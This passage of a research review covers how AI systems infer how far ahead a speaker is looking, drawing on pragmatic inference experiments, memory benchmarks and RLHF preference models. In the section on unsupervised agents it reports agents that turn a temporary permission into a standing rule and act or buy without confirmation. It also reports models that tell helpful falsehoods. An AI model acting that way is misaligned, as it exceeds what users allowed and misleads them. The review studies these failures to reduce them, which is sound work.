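Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warn against assuming that people are trying to teach. They distinguish a literal person, who simply pursues a goal, from a pedagogic one, who acts so that an observer can infer the goal. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

In one example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether people may step on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal walker is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic walker always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that the grass is forbidden and sees the person stay on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the walker is literal, becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the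 walker is pedagogic, becomes certain of it, and is wrong if the grass is allowed and the walker just happened to prefer the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one in any game where person and robot share the same payoff. Write *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, *r*₀ and *r*₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and *U* for their shared payoff. Then

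$$U(p_1, r_1) \ge U(p_1, r_0) \ge U(p_0, r_0) \ge U(p_0, r_1)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The middle one holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it. The last holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. Therefore, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

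They then used data Ho and colleagues collected in 2016 from 60 people moving through a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or lost them two points. Some participants simply earned points, while others knew that a learner would see their route. The robot had to work out which of eight reward functions was true. The literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

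One reason was that people differed. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in those simulations, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan hadn't identified.

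Sumers and colleagues offer horizon inference as a way to reduce this risk, and a good argument supports it. The proof compares robots that each commit to one view of the person, but a robot that considers both views and weighs them correctly will do at least as well on average as either of them. The mistaken-horizon simulation met this condition by design, because the guide followed the listener's speaker model exactly and *H* = 1 was among the horizons the listener considered.

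Real people offer no such guarantee. Milli and Dragan tried a similar remedy by giving the pedagogic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The mixture predicted people's actions far better, yet the robot's inferences didn't improve. They also prove that a model can become better at predicting behaviour while becoming worse at inferring the goals behind it. For example, suppose only guides who like green ever say "green is +2". Learning exactly how often they say it helps a tourist predict their remarks but not infer their preferences, because the remark already showed that they like green. If the tourist also becomes less accurate about a remark that other guides make too, the overall predictions may improve while the inferences get worse.

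Horizon inference also covers only part of the difference between teaching and not teaching. Sumers and colleagues describe it in a workshop abstract as keeping "uncertainty over the speaker's pedagogical intent", but even their one-patch guide (*H* = 1) chooses words to help the tourist. With that horizon, an instruction and an observed choice support the same inference, so the case also covers someone who simply picks a mushroom. It doesn't cover someone who says "blue ones are awful" to complain about lunch. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) addresses a different part of the problem by inferring how many rounds of reasoning speakers and listeners do about each other.

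Language may still suit this method better than walking does. In the grid experiment, teachers and non-teachers both produced routes, and the robot had to tell the two groups apart by details such as extra loops over safe tiles. A guide's choice between an instruction and a description is much easier to see. Sumers and colleagues also tested their listeners on remarks from real people. The latent-horizon listener did better than the literal one, which is stronger support than the simulations provide.

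### What the method needs

The listener needs to know what else the speaker could have said. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared it with the other packet will infer a liking for flashy packaging and high prices. In their simulations, some errors of this kind cancelled out on average. The worst errors occurred when the robot's list of options included an excellent one that the person had never considered. The robot treated that option as rejected, and in extreme cases inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

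A listener can make the same error about which words the speaker could have used. In the colour example, the tourist treated the instruction as a sign of a short horizon because the guide could have described a colour instead. If the two shared no language beyond the names of the mushrooms, the same remark should have raised the tourist's estimate of the chance of a single patch to only 62%, not 79%. The mushroom game has a complete list of possible remarks, but nobody can write such a list for ordinary English.

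The listener's prior over horizons also matters. Sumers and colleagues simulated a listener that gave equal weight to six horizons, so it began with only a 17% belief that a remark was about one patch. In the example with two remarks and known values, hearing "take the spotted red one" would raise that belief to 36%, so a tourist with this prior would still think the guide probably had later patches in mind. A tourist who began with equal belief in horizons of one patch and four would reach 75%. A sensible prior depends on the setting, since remarks at a lunch counter are more often about one meal than remarks in a cookery class are.

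Finally, speakers must choose their words roughly as the model predicts. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in a model of human behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if they are deliberately chosen to do so. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The listener also assumes that the speaker's values stay the same. Sumers and colleagues note that if those values change, following instructions literally may be the best strategy.

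Because the speaker model includes no preference for honesty, a listener who hears "spots are +1" still thinks that spots may well be worth 2. If the guide was simply telling the truth, the listener has ignored some of the information in that statement.

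## What 99 people said when the horizon was varied

Unlike simulated guides, people may not always follow the speaker model. Sumers and colleagues listed the reliance on simulations as an important limitation of their workshop version. For *How to talk so AI will learn*, they recruited 119 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, to play the mushroom guide.

Participants first learned what each colour and texture was worth. Anyone who failed a quiz on this left early with $2, and the rest earned $4 for a session that averaged 18.5 minutes. Those who passed then advised 28 tourists, making one remark to each. The screen showed a patch of three mushrooms and the tourist's itinerary, which included zero, one or three further patches whose contents the participant couldn't see, so the horizon was 1, 2 or 4. The researchers varied which colours and textures were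 valuable between participants, in case some features catch the eye, and afterwards translated all the answers back to the standard values.

To make a remark, the guide clicked "Instruct Them" and chose one of the nine mushrooms from a drop-down menu, or clicked "Teach Them" and chose one of 16 descriptions made from four features and four values. Sumers and colleagues left out red, solid and the value 0 so that describing wouldn't take much more effort than instructing. Participants never found out what the tourists picked, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help.

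After the researchers removed people who failed comprehension or attention checks, 99 participants remained. They made 2,772 remarks, of which 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 were descriptions.

### Longer itineraries, more descriptions

Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to everyone else. Their choice of remarks changed a great deal between one patch and two (χ² = 336.1, *p* < .001) and much less between two and four (χ² = 40.3, *p* = .04). The association between horizon and remark, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was about 0.43 for the first comparison and 0.15 for the second. The speaker model predicts such a difference because the present patch's weight falls from 1 to 1/2 when a second patch is added, and then to 1/4 when two more are added. However, the test treats all the remarks as independent even though each person made 28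 of them, so a *p*-value of .04 is weak evidence that people distinguish two patches from four.

People differed a lot in how much they favoured instructions. In the appendix, three people gave only instructions, three gave only descriptions and 93 used both, though the last figure is 96 in the main text. Nearly everyone shifted towards descriptions as the itinerary grew, but from different starting points. An instruction from someone who nearly always gives instructions is poor evidence of a short horizon. A listener could learn a guide's habits over several remarks, but the listeners in this study interpreted each remark on its own.

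People also kept giving instructions at horizons where a nearly optimal simulated guide would have stopped. The sample sizes in the tests imply that 939 of the remarks went to one-patch tourists. Even if all of those were instructions, at least 264 instructions went to tourists with more patches ahead, or about one remark in seven.

### What each listener learned

Sumers and colleagues then gave the remarks to simulated tourists, who interpreted them in different ways. The first measure was future reward, which is 0 for a tourist who picks at random and 1.75 for one who always picks the best mushroom.

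The second was *cumulative regret*, the reward a tourist loses while learning, compared with always picking the best mushroom. The tourist hears a remark, which shapes its starting beliefs, and then makes 25 picks, seeing a slightly noisy reward after each one. It learns by *Thompson sampling*. For each pick, it draws one set of feature values at random from its current beliefs, acts as if that set were true, and updates its beliefs on the result. Sumers and colleagues ran this five times for each remark and each listener.

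| Listener | Future reward (higher is better) | Regret after 25 picks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hears no remark | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes *H* = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes *H* = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows *H* | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers *H* | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every pragmatic listener did better than the literal one on both measures. But most of the reduction in regret came from hearing a remark at all. The literal tourist achieved about three quarters of the latent-horizon tourist's reduction, even though it had to obey an instruction every time the named mushroom appeared, including after it had learned that another one in the patch was better. Since 57% of the instructions named something other than spotted green, the best mushroom in the game, this obedience added to its regret later in the walk. A literal tourist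 that could drop an instruction after learning better would probably have narrowed the gap.

Inferring the horizon contributed even less. A listener who always assumed four patches got about four fifths of the latent-horizon listener's improvement over literal listening. Four was a decent guess for this mixture of itineraries, about a third of each length, but it would be a worse guess where people usually plan for a single choice, such as ordering lunch.

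### Why inferring the horizon could beat knowing it

The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.011 more future reward than the one that knew it, even though the second listener had more information. The second listener knew the itinerary on the screen, which isn't always what the guide had in mind.

Suppose a guide who likes giving instructions tells a tourist with four patches to visit, "take the spotted red one." A listener who knows that *H* = 4 expects this to be good advice for the whole walk, and so infers too much about red. The latent-horizon listener suspects that the guide was thinking only of the first patch. It gets the itinerary wrong but interprets the remark more sensibly. Sumers and colleagues also attribute the result to participants not following the theory perfectly.

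The scores at other values of β, the reliability that the listener expects of guides, fit this explanation. At β = 1 the known-horizon listener was ahead, by 0.87 to 0.85. The two tied at 2, and from 3 to 10 the latent-horizon listener led by 0.01 or 0.02. The more a listener trusts the speaker model, the more it loses when a guide departs from that model, and leaving the horizon open gives some protection. (Sumers and colleagues picked β = 3 for the main results because it worked well on these same remarks. That flatters the pragmatic listeners slightly but hardly affects the ranking.)

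The order reversed on regret, where the known-horizon listener did better by about 0.12 points over 25 picks (*p* = .03). Sumers and colleagues think this is probably because a listener who doesn't know the horizon ends up less certain about the values. Suppose one tourist is sure that green is worth 1, while another thinks it equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. They earn the same future reward, because that calculation has tourists choose by each mushroom's expected value. But in Thompson sampling, the second tourist starts out acting as if green were worthless half the time. So the latent-horizon listener can have slightly better average beliefs and still waste more picks on exploring.

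Both differences are tiny. The experiment gives good evidence that inferring the horizon is at most slightly worse than knowing it, but little evidence that it is better.

### Instructions gained and descriptions lost

On average, the latent-horizon listener earned 0.15 more than the literal listener, but the difference depended on the type of remark. It earned 0.42 more when the remark was an instruction and 0.07 less when it was a description.

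Pragmatic tourists gain more from instructions because they can apply them to mushrooms that weren't named. A tourist who hears "take the spotted green one" can infer that green and spots are probably good, whereas a literal tourist can use the instruction only if that mushroom turns up.

Descriptions already state a feature's value, and the participants' descriptions were almost always true. The speaker model predicted that many would be false. In 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, an imperfect speaker who cared only about the listener's reward made true statements just 36% of the time. When guides are honest, allowing for exaggeration only hurts the listener.

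A listener who interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.98, more than any listener in the table. This rule comes from hindsight, but it is simple and makes sense because it applies inference where the literal meaning is least useful.

The attention checks may have encouraged some of the honesty. Each participant saw eight extra trials in which they had to describe spots or stripes as worth either −1 or +1, and people who gave the false value more than once were excluded. Spots and stripes are also the only features on the menu that a guide could exaggerate, since green and blue were already at the ends of the scale. Stating the true values of these features eight times could have made the truth look like the expected answer.

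Later experiments suggest that this account is incomplete. Linglib lists the weights that Sumers and colleagues fitted in their 2023 work on truthfulness and relevance. People choosing freely from 30 descriptions put 55% of the weight on helpfulness and 45% on truth. In a second experiment, people asked to endorse particular remarks put 75% on helpfulness and 25% on truth. When the researchers pushed people towards one aim or the other, the weight on helpfulness ranged from 35% to 85% in the first experiment and from 15% to 90% in the second.

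Even the lowest of these weights on truth, 10%, is more than the 6% or so that was enough to favour the true remark in the patch of three red mushrooms. A speaker model with an honesty term, which Sumers and colleagues recommend adding, would therefore predict the true descriptions that people gave in 2022, and a listener built on it would have less reason to doubt them. But the right weight depends on who is speaking. When Liu and colleagues gave the guide's job to language models in 2024, prompting them to reason before answering made most of them say more false things, and far more of the falsehoods were helpful.

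### Assuming too short a horizon

In the workshop simulation, assuming too long a horizon was the harmful mistake, and it left a listener worse off than a literal one. With real remarks, however, the listener who always assumed one patch did much worse (0.83) than the one who always assumed four (0.91).

These results are consistent. The simulated guide always considered only one patch, so no listener there could assume too short a horizon. In the experiment, about two thirds of the remarks were for tourists with more than one patch to visit, and a one-patch listener misreads those badly. Suppose the guide says "green is +2" beside a patch with no green mushroom in it. If the guide cared only about that patch, green's value wouldn't affect which remark it made, so a listener who assumes *H* = 1 learns nothing about green from the most useful remark in the game.

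A fair comparison of the two mistakes would require scores split by the true horizon, which Sumers and colleagues plot for some listeners but not for the two that assumed a fixed horizon. The published totals allow a rough calculation. The four-patch listener beat the literal one by 0.12 on average. If it had gained nothing with one-patch guides, it would have needed a gain of about 0.18 on the remaining remarks. Fewer than 40% of those remarks were instructions, because more than half of the one-patch remarks were. If each type of remark gained about as much at every horizon, the latent-horizon listener improved by at most 0.13 on the remaining remarks, less than the 0.18 needed. So the four-patch listener probably beat the literal one even with one-patch guides, whereas the simulated four-patch listener did worse than the literal one.

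This may be because the analysis of the experiment used gentler settings (β = 3 and average reward) than the workshop simulation (β = 10 and total reward). Assuming too long a horizon probably does more harm when most remarks are about the present case.

### What the design can show

The experiment shows that a horizon everyone can see affects people's choice of words, at least between one patch and several. Whether a listener could infer people's own horizons from ordinary speech is a much harder question, and several features of the design made the experiment's task easier.

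The researchers assigned the horizon and displayed it beside every patch, and each participant saw short and long itineraries in the same session. This design invites people to treat the difference as important. During training, participants also read, under the heading "Instruct or Teach?", that an instruction sends tourists to a specific mushroom, that tourists will pick at random if it is missing, and that teaching gives them "general information". Someone who has just read this needs little understanding of how communication works to click "Teach" for a tourist with four patches to visit. In daily life, speakers don't choose between labeled buttons, and they may have no definite number of occasions in mind.

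The menu also gave the listener a complete list of possible remarks, and the values weren't the participants' own. Participants had memorised the values, could bring them up on the screen at any time, and all worked from the same underlying reward function. A listener that recovers one set of values from many remarks might do worse with another, for example one in which texture matters more than colour. The published scores measure how well the listeners recovered those values, but don't include how often the latent-horizon listener got the itinerary right.

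Some of the same researchers ran a teaching study without the menu, but they didn't vary the horizon. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired participants online. A learner steered a figure to collect coloured shapes worth +1 or −1, and only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the round as a demonstration while the learner watched. Among the 208 pairs who finished the first experiment, language conveyed the rule for the shapes' values better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who only watched tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one.

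*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found something similar with artificial agents playing a version of the bandit game. Demonstration did better when the task was easy, and language did better as the task became harder.

The second experiment in *Show or tell?*, with 284 pairs, shows a problem with inferring horizons. Sumers and colleagues hid the colour, shape and fill of the objects from some of the teachers, who could see only where the good and bad ones were. Teachers who could see the features mostly wrote about them. Those who couldn't wrote messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Hiding the features made little difference when teachers demonstrated instead of writing.

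The teachers wrote those messages about positions after the round was over, so they can only have meant them to help in later rounds. But the messages look short-horizon because they refer to particular objects in one layout. A latent-horizon listener would probably conclude that these teachers weren't thinking ahead, when they actually couldn't see the features they needed to describe.

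## Free-form requests, stated reasons and current language models

People speaking freely mix instructions and descriptions in one sentence, leave things out, and refer to whatever is in front of them. This makes it hard for a pragmatic listener to judge how likely each remark was. Researchers increasingly use language models for this, either to estimate how well a sentence fits a set of values or to identify what it seems to be about.

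### One request, two kinds of evidence

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied requests such as "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The request picks out a flight to book now. It also hints at what the customer cares about, because someone who mainly wanted an expensive seat could have called the same flight "the expensive one". In the notation of the mushroom game, their speaker model is

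$$S(u \mid w, s) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid w, s) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w)$$

*P*<sub>action</sub> is the probability that a customer with values *w* would say *u* to get the best of the available flights, *s*. *P*<sub>reward</sub> is the probability that they would say it to describe their tastes, whichever flights are available. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness".

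Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the cheapest, and the assistant thinks the customer is equally likely to care only about JetBlue or only about price. Both kinds of customer want this flight, and when they only want it booked, both call it "the JetBlue flight" half the time. When describing their tastes, customers who care about JetBlue mention it 90% of the time, and those who care about price mention it 10% of the time. After a request for "the JetBlue flight", the assistant is 50% confident that the customer cares about JetBlue if α is 1, 70% if α is 0.5, and 90% if α is 0.

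Lin and colleagues fixed α at 0.5. Their formula has the same form as the latent-horizon listener's, with two kinds of speaker in place of a range of horizons, so the listener already favours whichever kind better explains the words. But it gives the two kinds even odds before every remark, so it never learns that a particular customer only ever talks about the booking at hand. It also can't distinguish a customer thinking of two trips from one thinking of twenty.

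To test the model, they paired workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk in a booking game. One player, the customer, saw a set of weights on eight flight features, including price and carrier, and described the best of three flights to the other player, the assistant, who couldn't see the weights. In each later round, with three new flights, the assistant could either guess or ask for another description. Both players lost points for wrong guesses and earned more when the assistant guessed correctly without asking for another description, so customers had a reason to think beyond the first booking. Their 2,568 remarks still ranged from narrow ones, such as "i like the flight that is $64", to general ones, such as "anything but american".

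The researchers then measured how often each listener found the customer's best flight in 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time:

| Listener | Best flight found |
|---|---|
| Learns only from the flight requested (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Learns only from the description (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Uses both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Uses whichever of the first two works better each round | 62.9% |

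A listener who knew three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would score 60.2%. The evaluation covered only the 91 games in which players communicated best, so ordinary customers would probably be harder to learn from.

The last row shows roughly how much a listener might gain by judging each remark separately. The gain is 3.8 points over the fixed mixture, which is an overestimate because this listener chose between the two methods after seeing which gave the better result. Wording can also mislead. "The cheaper the better" sounds like a lasting preference, but it was among the remarks where the listener learned more from the requested flight than from the description. Customers also tended to repeat their strongest preferences, while each new flight they requested gave evidence about all eight features.

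### Learning from corrections, demonstrations and reasons

Later systems use large language models to work out which features a remark is about, but their designers still decide in advance how long the remark should apply.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, consider a driver who nudges the wheel of a semi-autonomous car and says, "Stay far from the cones!" The nudge alone is ambiguous, because steering away from a cone may also take the car out of its lane or towards a puddle. A language model marks the features that the remark concerns. A second one estimates how much each feature's weight should change and how confident it is. The car then updates each weight by

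$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\sigma^2 \Delta + \mu}{\Lambda \sigma^2 + 1}$$

Here μ is the change the words suggest, Δ is how much the nudge altered that feature, and σ² is the uncertainty about the words. Λ is how strongly the update favors the old weight, and it is low for features the remark concerns. If Λ is 1 and σ² is 0.1, the car adds 91% of μ and 9% of Δ to the old weight. If the remark is vague and σ² rises to 9, it adds 10% of μ and 90% of Δ.

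Abi Nader and colleagues measured how far the learned weights were from a known target. On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with nudges alone and 0.08 with nudges and speech. They then asked 15 non-experts to watch a target driving style and teach it to the car. QuickLAP came closer to the target than versions that learned only from nudges or only from speech.

Abi Nader and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same throughout an episode, and the car keeps each new weight until further feedback changes it. Some participants said things like "move to the right lane", which is an order about the next few seconds. Such phrases don't correspond directly to any of the car's features, so the system relied more on the nudge. Relying on the nudge limits the harm from misreading the words, but the nudge also changes the weights. Every participant was teaching a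 lasting style of driving, so the study can't show what happens when a driver wants something only once.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to hand over a mug of coffee. The robot represents the scene with 19 numbers, such as the positions of its gripper, a laptop and a person. Given a demonstration and the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", a language model lists the numbers that matter. Training then penalises any reward function whose output changes when the other numbers do. If the person says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right answer 76.4% of the time.

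The generalisation test used preferences absent from training. On a real arm, the gap between the system's chosen motions and the best available ones was 45% smaller than for an earlier method, which used the instruction only as an extra input. In simulation, the system matched the earlier method with as little as about a fifth of the demonstrations.

This robot's reward function depends on the current instruction, so "Stay away from the laptop" applies to all of the robot's motions until the next instruction replaces it. QuickLAP assumes the opposite and carries every remark forward. Neither system estimates how long the person meant the instruction to apply.

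In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add reasons to comparisons. For example, someone comparing two clips of a robot might prefer the one in which it picks up the larger cube, and add "because the cube is larger". If the larger cube was red in every clip, the choice alone can't show whether size or colour mattered.

Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each clip τ as a list of numbers φ(τ) and the reason as another list, ψ. It then finds the part of the clip that lines up with the reason:

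$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau) \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi$$

For example, if a clip is represented by (3, 4) and the reason by (1, 0), the part of the clip that lines up with the reason is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). Training pushes the reward function to explain the choice by the part that lines up. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainders to contribute equally to both clips' rewards, so that features outside the stated reason, such as colour, can't account for the choice.

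The researchers then swapped the colours. In the picking task, a model trained on two tasks without reasons identified the better clip 60% of the time, and ReCouPLe did so 82% of the time. With camera images, the figures were 17% and 71%. The 17% is far worse than chance because the model was choosing by colour. On a new task that combined skills from earlier ones, reasons raised accuracy from 55% to 66%. They helped even when only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason. However, a program generated all the choices and reasons, and real people may give vaguer or less accurate reasons.

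Stated reasons might also help a learner infer the planning horizon behind a preference. Someone who makes the same choice for different reasons may be planning over different horizons. "The early flight, because I have a meeting at noon" is about one trip, while "the early flight, because the airport is quieter" probably applies to the next trip too. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues used reasons about the robot's behaviour, such as keeping a firm grip, and treated each reason as valid wherever it came up. Their results show that reasons can identify the right feature, but leave open whether a learner can use them to infer how long a preference lasts.

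### For now or for good

An AI assistant with a memory has to judge whether a stated preference is lasting whenever it decides what to store. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, treats "I usually spend forty dollars" as worth remembering, but "only sixty tonight" as a condition on tonight's order. The assistant saves a personal fact only if a separate component, with a threshold of 0.8, detects that the user is explicitly stating something lasting or asking the assistant to remember it. This rule keeps out one-off requests, but it can also miss preferences that people mention in passing.

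According to *PersistBench* (2026), many deployed systems put the user's entire stored memory into every new conversation, which in effect gives every entry an unlimited horizon. Other systems retrieve only what seems relevant. One set-up in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) fetches the five memories closest in meaning to the current request. This keeps out unrelated topics but can still retrieve preferences that no longer apply, because "only sixty tonight" is also a close match for tomorrow's order.

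*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) tests the judgement directly. Each item contains the conversation in which some information came up, a possible memory entry, and a later situation in which it might be used. The model must choose among four actions:

- *Persist*, for preferences that the user explicitly described as lasting, and for other stable facts.
- *Ephemeral*, for information about one document, session or period.
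- *Verify*, for facts that may have changed.
- *Clarify*, when only the user can settle what they meant or how long it should hold.

If a user says "make it like last time" and several earlier documents fit, the benchmark's correct answer is to ask which one the user means. The answer key is deliberately cautious, and the benchmark doesn't present this policy as universally correct. A model could therefore lose marks for correctly guessing that a casual remark was meant to last.

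How long a memory should last also varies between people. One person may order a coffee on a whim, while another has ordered the same one for ten years. The benchmark in *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) accounts for this by making a memory's proper lifespan depend on the user's history as well as the type of information.

Even when a preference is known to be lasting, models often apply it where it doesn't belong. *PairPref* tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on pairs of situations where a stored preference should guide only one of the two answers. When writing freely, they got both answers right in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs and applied the preference to both in 71% to 92%. They did better when choosing from four prepared replies, with 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs correct, so part of the difficulty is acting on a distinction they can sometimes recognise.

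One of the test users drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, but is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list of replies. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to "skip the urn" and get coffee later at another shop.

A model can also apply a stored preference too broadly within a single answer. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a Gemini model left out decision-critical information in 16% of its answers, and a remembered preference raised that share to 64%. Someone who likes short answers presumably still wants facts that would change their decision.

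*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models did worse when they had to infer a preference from a related one than when the user had stated it. So a model may both apply a preference too readily in situations that resemble the original and miss what it implies elsewhere.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that, before storing a user's correction to a coding agent, determines whether the correction should last and whether it covers all work or only one project. The system doesn't store instructions that concern a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the rule's scope is unclear. On the ClawArena benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, an agent using this system violated users' preferences in 34.7% of rounds, compared with 73.6% for the best competing memory system.

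Choosing the relevant rules accounted for little of this, reducing violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points across all the models and benchmarks compared with showing the agent every rule. On ClawArena, checking the agent's work against the rules and requesting revisions made much more difference. The score counts only failures to follow a preference that applied, so an agent would rarely be penalized for turning a one-off request into a permanent rule. Zhou and colleagues used real corrections from one user in a smaller study, but they kept only recurring complaints. Including one-off complaints would have better tested whether a system can distinguish one-off requests from lasting preferences.

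None of these tests compares a model's guess with the horizon a real speaker had in mind. Researchers could make this comparison by assigning people a horizon, as in the mushroom experiment, and letting them write whatever they like.

### Agents that work alone

Someone chatting with an assistant can correct a misunderstanding in the next message, but an agent that works unsupervised for hours may make hundreds of decisions under one request before anyone looks at the result. In the mushroom game's terms, *H* has gone from 1 to several hundred, and the speaker could see almost none of the patches in advance. If each mistaken decision takes a minute to undo, correcting one misread chat message takes a minute, while correcting 300 decisions based on the same misreading takes five hours.

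Mistaking a temporary permission for a permanent one is especially risky. *LifeFuse-Mem* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must ask the user before taking any external action. During a debugging session, the user tells it to skip the confirmations because everything is running in a sandbox, a closed test environment. If the agent's memory records this as a general rule, the agent may later act without asking on a live system. Zhao and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping temporary and permanent information in partly separate areas of memory. However, the system learns to distinguish the two from labels in its training data, and the paper does not claim that it could do so without them.

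An agent can also create the problem through its own notes. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that turn a one-time request from a harmless session into a standing rule. Its scripted tests always follow that session with a task outside the memory's scope, so they can't show how often this happens in practice. *Always-On Agents* describes a more gradual version, in which a preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to buy things without confirmation, even if it never badly misreads a single remark.

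*The Memory Trap* recommends that notes record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and that agents ask before relying on a remembered preference to do something irreversible. The case for asking is strong even when the agent is fairly confident. If there is a 10% chance that a permission has lapsed and a mistake would waste five hours, going ahead wastes an expected 30 minutes, while asking takes one minute. But an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for a reply, in which case asking also takes hours.

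That makes what the user says at the start more important. Users can state the horizon outright. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, includes a prompt that describes how an agent should write and adds that this is a lasting rule, "not a one-off adjustment". Users can also give a reason, such as "Skip the confirmations, because this is a sandbox", which gives the agent a condition it can check before each new task.

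In the mushroom simulations, descriptions became more useful than instructions as the walk grew longer. A similar argument supports telling an unsupervised agent what matters and why. The agent must then judge whether the reason still applies, and current models do poorly on *PairPref*, so a fixed rule to ask first is probably still safer for irreversible actions.

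## How far ahead people look when they compare or rate behaviour

Much of what AI systems learn about preferences comes from people's judgements rather than their requests. A person watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two replies from a chatbot, and picks the better one. Researchers call training on such judgements *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The robot carries on after the clip ends, and the rater may not have thought about what it will do next. The unknown horizon is the planning depth, which is how far past the end of the clip the rater looks.

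### Where the clip leaves the agent

In the technical literature a clip is a *segment*, written σ. It starts in state *s*₀, lasts *n* steps and ends in state *s<sub>n</sub>*, with reward *r<sub>t</sub>* at step *t*. The simplest assumption is that people add up the reward inside the segment, which gives its *partial return*:

$$\Sigma_\sigma r = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

They then choose between two segments by softmax:

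$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r \,-\, \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r)}}$$

where σ₁ ≻ σ₂ means that the person prefers the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all recent work had made this assumption, and that it leads to odd predictions. A clip that stops just before a car hits a wall has a better partial return than one in which the car scrapes the wall and escapes.

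They proposed that people judge a segment by how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Write *V\**(*s*) for the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from state *s* onwards. When every action has a predictable result, the *regret* of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\right)$$

The first term is what the agent could have achieved from the start. The bracket adds what it collected to what it can still achieve. The regret preference model uses the same softmax rule, with regret counting against a segment. (Cumulative regret, which the mushroom experiment used, is a different measure.)

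Suppose a delivery van loses a point for every step until it reaches its destination. Two clips each show two steps, with the van starting five steps away. In one, the van drives towards the destination, and in the other it drives the wrong way.

| | Partial return | Value at the start | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the destination | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Drives away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

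The partial return model predicts a coin flip. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat a third quantity as a separate model. The *change in expected return* is

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \left(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\right) - V^*(s_0)$$

In the van example this is just regret with the sign reversed. The two differ when luck is involved, because regret then judges each decision by its average result:

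$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *Q\**(*s*, *a*) is the average total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that costs 2 points and has a one-in-ten chance of paying 10 loses a point on average, so its regret is 1 whether or not the ticket wins. The change in expected return is +8 for a winning ticket and −2 for a losing one.

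The partial return model assumes that raters have no foresight past the last frame, while the other two models assume perfect foresight, including knowledge of the best route from every point to the end of the task. Most people presumably fall somewhere in between.

### Which model fits people's choices

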